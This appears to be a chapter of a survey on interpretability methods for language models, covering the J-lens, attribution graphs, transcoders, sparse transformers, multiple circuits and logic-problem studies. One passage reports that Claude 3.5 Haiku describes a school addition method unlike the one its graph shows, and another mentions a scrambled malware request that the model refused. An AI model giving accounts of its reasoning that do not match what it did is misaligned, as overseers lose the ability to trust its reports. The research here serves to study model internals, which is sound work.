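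Another doubt is whether the J-lens has found the part of the activation that matters, since a concept could leave traces in many places. The experiment that addresses this separates the part of an activation that J-lens vectors can reproduce from the rest. A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so unrestricted combinations of J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that can be written as a sum of only a few J-lens vectors (usually at most 25) with no negative weights. The J-space component of an activation is the closest such sum, and the remainder is what is left. In the middle layers, the J-space component explains at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions would.

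The researchers built a new representation of each hidden step without the J-lens. They averaged activations over many prompts that implied the same concept, then subtracted the average for all concepts. They split each representation into its J-space component, which accounted for roughly 10 to 15% of the variance, and the remainder. Then they repeated the swaps on 90 two-hop questions.

| What they swapped | Answers that changed to match |
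|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component only | 61% |
| Remainder only | 28% |
| Remainder only, with the J-space component held fixed | 6% |

The last row accounts for the effect in the row above it. After a swap in the remainder, later layers can recompute the new concept and write it into the J-space. Clamping the J-space component (holding it at its original value) blocks that route and removes almost all of the effect. So although the remainder holds most of what a probe could detect about the hidden step, it hardly influences the answer except through the J-space.

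### Three numbers on the way to 49

A two-hop question has a single hidden step. To study a longer chain, Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, which it answers correctly in one pass. The natural solution is to compute 21, then 42, then 49. At the last token of the prompt, the J-lens gave the top rank to 21 at around layer 71, to 42 about eight layers later, and to 49 only in the final layers.

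The researchers checked this order with a method that does not depend on the lens. To replace 21 with another number, they averaged activations over many prompts in which the sum in brackets was that number, subtracted the average over prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference to the residual stream at one layer. This edit changed the model's answer when made around layer 71, but not earlier or later. The equivalent edit to 42 worked around layer 79, and the edit to 49 worked only in the last few layers. Nanda finds the agreement between the two methods persuasive, but he notes that the researchers sampled only some of the layers, so the stages may overlap more than they appear to in the graphs.

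Coordinate swaps on Sonnet 4.5 show what the model does with each number.

| Swap | Remaining calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 becomes 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 becomes the top answer |
| 42 becomes 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| "doubled" becomes "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| 7 becomes another number | 42 + the new number | The implied answer becomes more likely, but 49 stays on top |
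| 4 or 17 becomes another number | The new sum × 2 + 7 | Essentially no effect |

The first two rows are the most informative. Both put 63 into the model, but the answers are 133 and 70 because different calculations follow. If the edit only pushed the model towards saying a number, that would not explain the difference. "Doubled" is also surprising because the word is not in the prompt. The model seems to have merged the multiplication sign and the 2 into one operation, and the 2 never appears alone in the lens.

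The bottom row shows the limit of this explanation. The lens shows 21 as a finished result, and editing the "4" and "17" directions does not change it, so the first addition must happen somewhere the lens does not reach. The J-lens can therefore show that the model holds 21, uses it and doubles it, but not how it adds 4 to 17.

### One representation, several uses

An efficient model would keep one representation of `second` and use it for every operation on that variable, from comparing it with a new number to returning it. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues tested for this kind of sharing by swapping "France" for "China" in prompts that asked different things about France. They found that the same edit changed the model's answers to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language, Asia for the continent and the yuan for the currency, and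 concluded that all four computations draw on one shared representation.

The full results are more mixed. The researchers ran 192 trials with four kinds of concept (countries, months, animals and number words), each in four types of question. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 trials, or 40%. Doubling its strength raised that to 101. At ordinary strength, the swap worked in 42 of the 48 trials with countries and in none with number words.

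Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. For number words, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may do arithmetic on small whole numbers outside the J-space, or may represent these numbers in the J-space along directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for their tokens. The arithmetic problem shows a similar pattern. Swaps of the given numbers 4 and 17 failed, but swaps of the computed numbers 21 and 42 worked. This is only one problem, but it suggests that the lens could be better at finding the values a program computes than the ones it starts with.

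### Results the lens does not show

The J-lens can also miss a value that the model must be using. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages in which every line broke at about the same width, and asked it to continue. The model broke its lines in the right place, which requires some record of how many characters a line contains. But the lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt, and an edit that changed every count in the forties to one in the sixties did not move the line breaks.

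When asked how long a line was, the same model answered 46. Numbers now appeared in the lens at twenty positions, and the edit changed the answer to 65. When the model was asked only for the first letter of the count, the edit changed its answer from "F" to "S", the first letter of a number in the sixties. The result held across eleven passages. A model could evidently also keep track of `second` without the variable appearing in the lens, so its absence there would not prove that the model has lost track of it.

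A similar experiment used passages in Spanish. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named French as the language of the passage and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In this case the lens did show "Spanish" during the continuation, but the model did not depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space matters when a model has to report information or put it to a new use, and that well-practised tasks bypass it. They admit that they cannot predict whether an unfamiliar task will depend on the J-space. Debugging could plausibly involve both kinds of task.

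For a broader test, they removed the J-space's main contents altogether. At every position, over a band of layers, they deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors. They spared any token that was among the ten likeliest outputs of an unedited run, so that the deletion would not simply remove the answer. The heaviest version, which covered the most layers, reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The full set had fourteen tests:

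| Effect of removing the J-space contents | Tests |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even in the heaviest version | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, copying answers from a passage (SQuAD), judging sentiment, judging grammar |
| Sonnet 4.5 falls well below an intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop questions, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, trivia questions, summaries, translation, writing sonnets |
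| Depends on whether the model writes out its steps | Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), answered directly and with a chain of thought |

On GSM8K, the model held up much better when it wrote out its steps than when it answered the same problems directly. The researchers attribute this to written steps replacing hidden ones, since a model that has written 42 no longer has to hold it in the J-space. That fits the theoretical case for chains of thought, and it means the J-space may matter less to a model that reasons at length in writing before it fixes a bug.

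The division between the first two groups is harder to interpret. Anthropic says that recalling simple facts does not involve the J-space, but trivia questions are in the group where performance fell. The form of the answer may account for some of the difference, since all five unaffected tests let the model choose from a fixed set of answers or copy one from the text, whereas most of the affected tests made it produce the answer itself. Nanda also warns that deleting a lens vector removes only part of a concept, so the model might be using what is left to do the unaffected tasks. None of the fourteen tests involves programming.

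### What a list of words leaves out

Even a perfect J-lens would return only a list of words. Suppose a model had just processed [7, 3, 5] in the second-largest function, and the lens's top entries were "first", "second", "7" and "5". The list would be the same whether the model had `first` at 7 and `second` at 5 or had swapped the two values. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens does not show how concepts are bound together, and they think the J-space may well have structure that their method cannot detect. When Claude processed faulty code, Anthropic found "ERROR" in its J-space, but that word alone does not identify the faulty line.

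The J-lens can also only read out words that are single tokens. On a question whose hidden step was photosynthesis, the closest it came was "phot". This is a problem for code, where variable and function names often take several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around this with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, they collected passages that led up to the word but stopped just before it, then built the word's vector from the average activation at that point. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the names' first tokens did not have this effect. However, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate step, as the tuned lens does.

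The J-space also seems to have limited room for unrelated items. As the model read long lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far appeared in the lens at any one comma, and only one or two at any single layer. A program's variables might not all fit if there were a dozen unrelated ones, but the model could still track them because attention can retrieve information from earlier positions.

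The largest gap is how content gets into the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues found part of the mechanism that moves its contents around. When they switched off the 1% of attention heads that seemed most specialised for this, 67% of the lens's top 25 words stayed in the list at the worst-affected layers, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions. But the line-length experiment shows that the same count enters the J-space for one question and not for another, and the researchers say they have not identified what determines this. For debugging, it would be most useful to know what leads the model to register a wrong value as an error when it processes so many other values without flagging them.

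### Nanda's verdict and later work

Anthropic invited Nanda to write his review and gave him an advance draft, though he works for a competitor. He separates four claims. He considers the evidence overwhelming that models have a space where they store some intermediate results during a forward pass. He is also persuaded that the J-lens reaches this space and does so better than the logit lens. He is more reserved about the lens's practical value and expects it to suggest hypotheses, miss important things and produce false positives. He takes no strong position on the fourth claim, which compares the J-space to a "global workspace", the shared channel through which some neuroscientists think information becomes available to many parts of the brain at once. The swap experiments don't depend on this comparison. Nanda is also unconvinced by some of the finer claims about the structure of the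 J-space, which he thinks may have other explanations or may not hold in other models.

Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B matters more than his opinion, because Gurnee and colleagues worked almost entirely on Claude. He and two co-workers averaged the Jacobian over 25 prompts instead of a thousand, and he reports that the core claims held up. The replication also produced the preliminary signs, mentioned earlier, of a variable that records a procedure. After a line that might be poetry, the lens returned Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean", followed shortly by "song" or "poem". Steering the model away from those tokens made it worse at working out the context of ambiguous sentences. Nanda cautions that the tokens might just be a sign of confusion.

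Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know whether small models have an equally rich J-space, or any at all. The Gemma example in *J-Space* involved only reading the activations, with no attempt to change an answer.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) also questions how the lens is built. It argues that averaging over every position adds noise from unimportant positions. Using only the 10 to 20% of positions where the Jacobian is largest made the lens significantly better. If so, some of the failed swaps may be due to a crude lens, and the success rates of 54% and 70% would understate how often these models rely on a hidden step. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, other researchers have applied the lens to looped transformers. These models reuse layers within a pass, as GPT-6 Astra reportedly does, so they have room for longer chains of hidden steps than the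 models Anthropic tested.

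## Tracing the steps of a computation

The J-lens showed that Claude Opus 4.5 represented the intermediate result 21 while computing 49, but not how the model added 4 and 17 to get 21. To explain such a step, researchers need parts of the network that a person can understand and a way to measure how much each part contributes to the next.

Most neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. To try to separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such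 as Texas or numbers ending in 6.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activation at one point in the network, but not what the next MLP does with it. A transcoder describes that step by learning to predict the MLP's output from its input, also with only a few active features. A researcher can then substitute the transcoder for the MLP and follow a computation from feature to feature without going through the neurons.

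### Building a replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If *x*<sup>ℓ</sup> is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features *a*<sup>ℓ</sup> and the predicted MLP output *ŷ*<sup>ℓ</sup> are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\, a^k$$

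JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, and training penalises both prediction errors and active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, had 30 million features. On average, about 235 of them were active per token, and the normalised prediction error was 21.7%.

Putting the transcoder in place of all the MLPs gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original about half the time, on a test that left out easy predictions. A model that is wrong half the time is a poor guide to the original, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They make two further changes:

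- They hold the attention patterns, and the divisors the network uses to rescale its activations, at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt.
- At each layer and position, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction.

The local version reproduces the original's output exactly, but only on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

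It is also uncertain how much transcoders improve on the neurons they replace. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, a paper from October 2026, argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". It compares graphs built directly from neurons with graphs built from transcoders, measuring how much of each model's computation they captured on 30 prompts. With 10 to 100 active units, graphs from one family of transcoders, Gemma Scope, captured more than the neuron graphs, but graphs from another family did not.

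### From features to a graph

With attention and rescaling held fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. The effect of one feature on the input to another is therefore a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

Here *a*<sub>s</sub> is the activation of the source feature, and *w*<sub>s→t</sub> is the sum over every direct route from it to the target, including routes through attention heads to later positions. *h*<sub>t</sub> is the target's total input before its threshold. In a made-up example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, the edge between them is 2.

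An attribution graph shows these edges for one prompt and one output token. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the most likely output tokens, and error nodes, which represent the differences that the researchers added back. An error node can affect later features, but it has no incoming edges and no interpretation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the graph's direct effects are exact but omit any effect a feature has on the attention patterns.

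Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the size of every edge, ignore its sign, and rescale the edges so that those entering each node sum to one. If *M* is the resulting table of edges, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

Researchers then discard the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by a fifth. Finally, they label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group related features by hand into "supernodes".

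### Dallas, Texas, Austin

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" activates features that make the model output the name of a capital. The two paths meet at features that promote "Austin".

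The graph describes the local replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the same features in Haiku itself.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" barely changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" barely changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model's answer is no longer a capital |
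| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

Lindsey and colleagues took the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland. Similar swaps that replaced Texas with somewhere other than a US state needed a stronger edit. The Sacramento result resembles the swap of a spider for an ant, but the graph also describes where "Texas" comes from and what it feeds into. They regard changes in the model's answer as the best evidence, because their way of editing features guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features.

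The graph also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses Texas. The model may well have memorised that pairing, but the path could also be an artefact of the cross-layer transcoders used to build the graph. In the LessWrong post *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, transcoders applied to a toy network with a known computation rewrote multi-step circuits as sums of one-step circuits. The result still matched the network's behaviour, and common sparsity penalties encouraged the rewriting. This bias is less likely to create a false intermediate step than a false shortcut, so the path through Texas is the safer finding.

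Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. On a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders that each covered a single layer showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing one another from layer to layer. The cross-layer version hid this interaction, which makes the graph simpler but is a drawback when studying how many steps a model takes.

### Two routes to 95

Haiku's method for adding 36 and 59 comes closer to an algorithm-level explanation. The graph has two main routes:

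- An approximate route combines "near 36" with "near 60" and produces "the sum is near 92".
- A last-digit route combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and produces "the sum ends in 5".

Together they leave 95 as the answer. The features that combine two digits work like entries in a memorised addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs them. A feature adds up its inputs and activates if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a feature tried to detect every pair of digits that sums to 5, with its input from each pair written as *f*. Because each digit contributes separately,

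$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

If the feature activates on both correct pairs, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive. The feature would then also activate on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. (This assumes a threshold of zero, with any offset included in *f*.) So the network cannot go from digits to a general "sum is 5" feature in one step, and the table entries provide the intermediate step.

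When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features, Haiku answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. But doubling the remaining digit doesn't explain both results, because suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, and 6 + 6 would give an answer ending in 2. The graph correctly predicted which route the suppression would disrupt, but not the exact wrong answer.

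A better test used text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Haiku was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The table entry for 6 + 9 was active as the model predicted 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the entry for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as the explanation implies. The model evidently reuses the same addition step in different tasks, but they could not say how it recognises that a citation calls for addition.

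The example closest to running a program is the line `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, which Haiku completes with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting 9. Together with features that represent the type of expression, they also activate later features that use the 9 in the multiplication. The graph suggests how a model can use an intermediate value without giving it as the answer.

When asked how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, Haiku described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the graph for that answer contained the same two routes as before. The model's explanation is therefore not a reliable record of its method, and chains of thought have the same problem.

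### Why a bug is harder to trace

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they note that this figure is hard to quantify. They add that the cases they published are the successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Debugging would probably be among the harder cases.

Attention is the main reason. To replace the `0` in the second-largest function, a model has to select that line from all the others, probably in large part through its attention heads. An attribution graph takes the heads' attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this gap with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph attributes the answer "B" mainly to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which is active on the correct option. It doesn't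 explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. A graph of a bug fix could likewise show that information came from the second line without explaining how the model selected that line.

Error nodes can hide the steps of a computation. Ameisen and colleagues graphed how a model processed a request for malware written with scrambled letters and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led the model to refuse. The transcoder had been trained on little text like this. Unusual code might cause the same difficulty, but they did not test that.

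Graphs also show only active features by default. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, and a wrong answer may depend on those features being inactive. Similarly, a model might overlook a bug because an "error" feature did not activate, and a researcher would have to know which of 30 million features to look for.

Longer programs take more work to trace. At Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, a 100-token program would activate about 23,500 features before the model had written anything. Each graph explains a single output token, so explaining a whole repair would take many graphs. Longer computations are also harder to predict. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the real one, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean exactly the same direction), but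 became less similar with each further layer.

A graph for one faulty program may not apply to the next, because the same concept can involve different features in different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all twelve. They therefore group features by hand, which takes time and depends on judgement. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate the grouping. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to replace separate graphs with one set of connections that would hold for every prompt. This worked well for addition, but elsewhere many of the strongest connections linked features that are never active together.

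### Explaining attention

The queries and keys that determine a head's attention both come from the residual stream, which is approximately a sum of features. Leaving out rescaling and error terms, the product of a query and a key is therefore a sum over pairs of features:

$$q \cdot k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; d_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_j$$

Here *a*<sub>i</sub> and *b*<sub>j</sub> are the activations of features at the two positions, the *d*s are those features' directions, and *W*<sub>Q</sub> and *W*<sub>K</sub> are the matrices that produce queries and keys. A large term means that its two features make the head attend from one position to the other. With 235 active features at each position, one head could have about 55,000 terms for a single pair of positions.

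Anthropic first tried a different method, described in an April 2025 update to its Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers. It used transcoders that imitate attention layers. Each feature in these transcoders combines the attention patterns of the model's existing heads in its own proportions. This can show which heads carry which information, but it doesn't explain the patterns, because it takes them from the model. Three months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explained the patterns in terms of pairs of features and added the results to attribution graphs.

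A later Transformer Circuits Thread article applied this to a head that helps with rhymes. As the model processes "gleam", the head attends back to the line break after "dream". The strongest interactions involved features for the rhyming sound at the end of a line, whereas a head that copies repeated text would match "the current token is X" with "the previous token was X". The equivalent for debugging would be to find which features of the wrong result match which features of the faulty line.

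*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (ICML 2026) splits the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable parts. In large language models, some of these parts carry "binding" features, which tie one item to another. The J-lens cannot show this kind of structure.

Many heads often contribute to the same computation, so an explanation can involve dozens of them. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) addressed this by training a model further so that its heads attended to fewer positions. Accounting for 90% of the attribution between features took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the altered model than in an ordinary GPT-2. The resulting explanation is simpler, but it describes the altered model rather than the original.

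### Models with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI took the same idea much further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the parameters to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has so few connections that a researcher can read them directly, without a transcoder.

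Researchers tested sparse language models on 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still do it while every other component was held at its average value. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing the circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance.

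In one task, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark and another distinguishes double from single. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the end of the string. Unlike an ordinary attribution graph, this circuit explains why the head attends where it does.

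In another task, the model had to close a list with `]` or, if the list was inside another list, with `]]`. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for `]]`. This is a flawed way to count, and Gao and colleagues used the flaws to predict mistakes. Unmatched brackets in a comment should raise the average and make the model write `]]` after a simple list. A very long nested list should dilute the average and make it write `]`. Both predictions were correct, which brings this result closer to the predictive standard of explanation than most results in the field. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

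The most relevant task for debugging required the model to track a variable's type. A program sets `current` to either `set()` or an empty string, and the model must later predict whether `.add` or `+=` follows the name. One head copies the name `current` onto the token that holds the initial value. When the name appears again, another head finds that position and retrieves the type. Gao and colleagues are less sure of this account than of the one for quotation marks. The task is also simpler than following `second`, because the circuit looks up a value that the program set once, whereas a loop keeps replacing the value.

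Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters while keeping them interpretable, and they doubt that such models will ever match the best dense ones. They have therefore begun training sparse models alongside dense ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and carried the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit to make the model end a line with a colon had a weaker effect.

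### One task, many circuits

Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit for each task, but a different circuit might do the same task just as well. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such alternatives in GPT-2. Their main example was a standard test in which the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once.

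They treated the model as a graph of about 32,500 connections between attention heads, MLPs, the input and the output. Their search minimised a sum of four penalties:

$$L = L_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{overlap}}$$

The first three favour a circuit that does the task by itself and has few connections, and whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. The last penalises connections that an earlier search used. When testing a circuit, Chen and colleagues set the signals along all other connections to zero.

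Researchers found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each answered every question correctly. The circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those used by either. Pairs of circuits for eight other tasks overlapped by 5% to 11%, and the overlap was highest on a task involving Python documentation. After twenty searches on the names task, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. When the researchers dropped the overlap penalty and varied only the random starting point, still only 20 connections appeared in every circuit.

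Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop describing a circuit as *the* mechanism for a task. They also prove, under some assumptions, that a large network will contain many circuits for the same task, because different subsets of a huge number of small contributions can add up to nearly the same result. They still consider each circuit a real and causally relevant way of doing the task.

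The paper's results give defenders of circuits a good deal of support. The overlap is small, but it is twice the roughly 46 connections that two random selections of the same sizes would share. Twenty random selections would almost certainly have no connections in common, whereas all twenty circuits share 11. Those 11 can do the task alone with over 90% accuracy, and a chain of three of them reaches 86.7%. The model seems to have a small core with a backup, because removing any one of those three from the full model makes almost no difference, but removing any two cuts accuracy from 100% to about 31%.

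Chen and colleagues reply that the core is not essential either. They split the task according to which name comes first, and for each half they found sparse circuits that avoid all three connections. However, the intact model may not rely on a circuit that works when everything else is switched off. Removing the first of the two perfect circuits leaves 93% of the second in place, along with the rest of the network, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about chance. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

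How much the circuits disagree also depends on what the search has to preserve. With another search method, the two least similar circuits for the names task overlapped by 6% when they only had to choose the right name, and by 34% when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues suspect that the stricter requirement makes the search keep connections unrelated to the task. That requirement also comes closer to explaining what the model does, although even then most connections differ.

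Two circuits can have different connections and still carry out the same algorithm, just as two programs can compute the same values with different code. Chen and colleagues found that their circuits distribute connections across the layers differently. They take this as a sign of real structural differences, but it doesn't establish what each circuit computes. Researchers could test that more directly with causal abstraction, by changing each circuit's internal representation of which name is repeated and checking whether both circuits' answers change in the same way.

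## Logic problems the model has not seen before

Researchers usually trace circuits on prompts they have chosen in advance, whereas a programmer's code is usually at least partly new to the model. The variable names might be new while the bug appears in textbooks, or nobody may have written about the bug before. It matters which part is new, because a mechanism that handles the first case may not handle the second.

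### Degrees of novelty

A problem can be new in at least four ways.

| What is new | Familiar problem | New problem |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | 44 + 22 | forty-four plus twenty-two |
| The facts, in a familiar pattern | A implies B, and A holds | Q implies K, and Q holds |
| The combination of known steps | Find the highest common factor of two whole numbers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
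| The method | Count the five-letter words you can make from three Cs, two As and two Ts | Count the *n*-letter words you can make from *n* − 1 each of C, A and B |

The last two rows come from *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a set of mathematics problems sorted by how far they depart from a model's training examples. The usual way to solve the first counting problem is to take each possible number of Cs in turn, which becomes unwieldy when *n* can be anything. It is easier to count all 3ⁿ words as if the letters were unlimited, then subtract the three that use a single letter *n* times, leaving 3ⁿ − 3.

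Sun and colleagues also tested larger versions of familiar problems, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after training on an eight-sided one. Training helped Qwen models a lot with these larger problems, a little with new combinations, and hardly at all with new methods. Those models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do, but the order of difficulty is plausible.

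Even the second row covers a range of cases. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on the string APPL. For that model, PALP is a new arrangement of familiar letters, while APPY contains a letter, Y, that did not appear in that role in training.

Whether a problem is new to a model depends on its training data, which the developers of leading models don't publish. Researchers can still control what is new to the model by using random symbols, or by training a small model from scratch on data they have written themselves. But the tasks or models they study this way are much simpler than the ones people use.

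### Rules or shortcuts

Suppose A implies B, B implies C, and A holds. Does C follow? Applying the rules takes two steps, from A to B and from B to C. But a model could also answer "yes" because one of the rules ends in C, or because the two rules share a letter. It would be right without having deduced anything. Small changes to the problem expose both shortcuts:

| Rules | Given | Does C follow? | "Yes if a rule ends in C" | "Yes if the rules share a letter" |
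|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B, B → C | A | yes | yes | yes |
| A → B, D → C | A | no | yes | no |
| B → A, B → C | A | no | yes | yes |
| A → B, B → C | D | no | yes | yes |

Models do take shortcuts of this kind. Pan and colleagues describe a study in which models doing arithmetic without written steps treated operations as if their order made no difference. The models did well on problems with a fixed template, but their performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the premises.

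*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports a similar test on models trained for the purpose. In some of the training data, the researchers tied particular tokens to particular roles in a rule. They then reversed the roles, which should cause errors in a model that has learned where each token usually goes but not in one that has learned the rule. Models trained on a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed if the roles had been completely fixed during training. Models trained on a larger vocabulary did well no matter how strongly the tokens had been tied to their roles.

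A model can also learn a shortcut even when it could learn the rule. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that training favours the simpler solution, which may depend on irrelevant parts of the text. Such a solution fits the training data but fails when those parts change.

Changing the prompt can rule out only the shortcuts that a researcher has thought of. With two rules there are so few possible arrangements that a model might simply have learned the answer to each. A model that applies the rules forwards also has to use B on the way, so a more direct test is to patch the activation for "B is true" from the original problem into problems in which nothing establishes B:

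| Problem that receives the patch | Unpatched answer | If the model applies the rules | If it skips B | If the patch just favours "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B, B → C, given D | no | yes | no | yes |
| A → B, E → C, given D | no | no | no | yes |

The second row is the control. Knowing B should help only when a rule leads from B to C.

A negative result would need careful interpretation, though, because a model can apply rules without ever representing "B is true". It could start from the question, work out that C needs B and B needs A, and then look for A. According to Pan and colleagues, the small transformer in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* worked backwards from its goal in much this way, moving up a tree one level per layer. For such a model, the researcher would have to patch the representation of "B is needed" instead.

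A model may also contain both a rule and memorised answers. *Reason to Rote* (2025) compared the circuits a model used for memorised answers with those it used for answers that followed the rule. The rule's circuit appeared to be part of the memorisation circuit, so finding one doesn't show that the other is absent.

### Short logical expressions

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied prompts like this one:

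`A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is`

The sign ¬ means "not", so the answer is True. If B becomes True, the answer becomes False. The researchers built 20,000 such pairs covering 11 kinds of logical rule. Just under half needed one step and the rest needed two. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B had to answer immediately, without writing any steps.

First, they erased one part of the prompt at a time by replacing its activations at each layer with an average. Erasing the facts did the most damage in the early layers, erasing the expression in the middle layers, and erasing the final "C is" in the late layers. Some order like this is almost inevitable, because the answer appears at the last token and information has to reach that token by the final layer. More interestingly, the order stayed the same when the prompt gave the expression before the facts.

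Patching single tokens then showed that most of the useful information was at the end of each part: the word True or False that completes a fact, the last token of the expression, and the last token of the prompt. The truth values also kept some influence in the late layers, especially for rules that were harder for the models (average correlation of 0.45). Chen, Yan and colleagues suggest that a model keeps going back to the facts when it can't carry everything forward at once.

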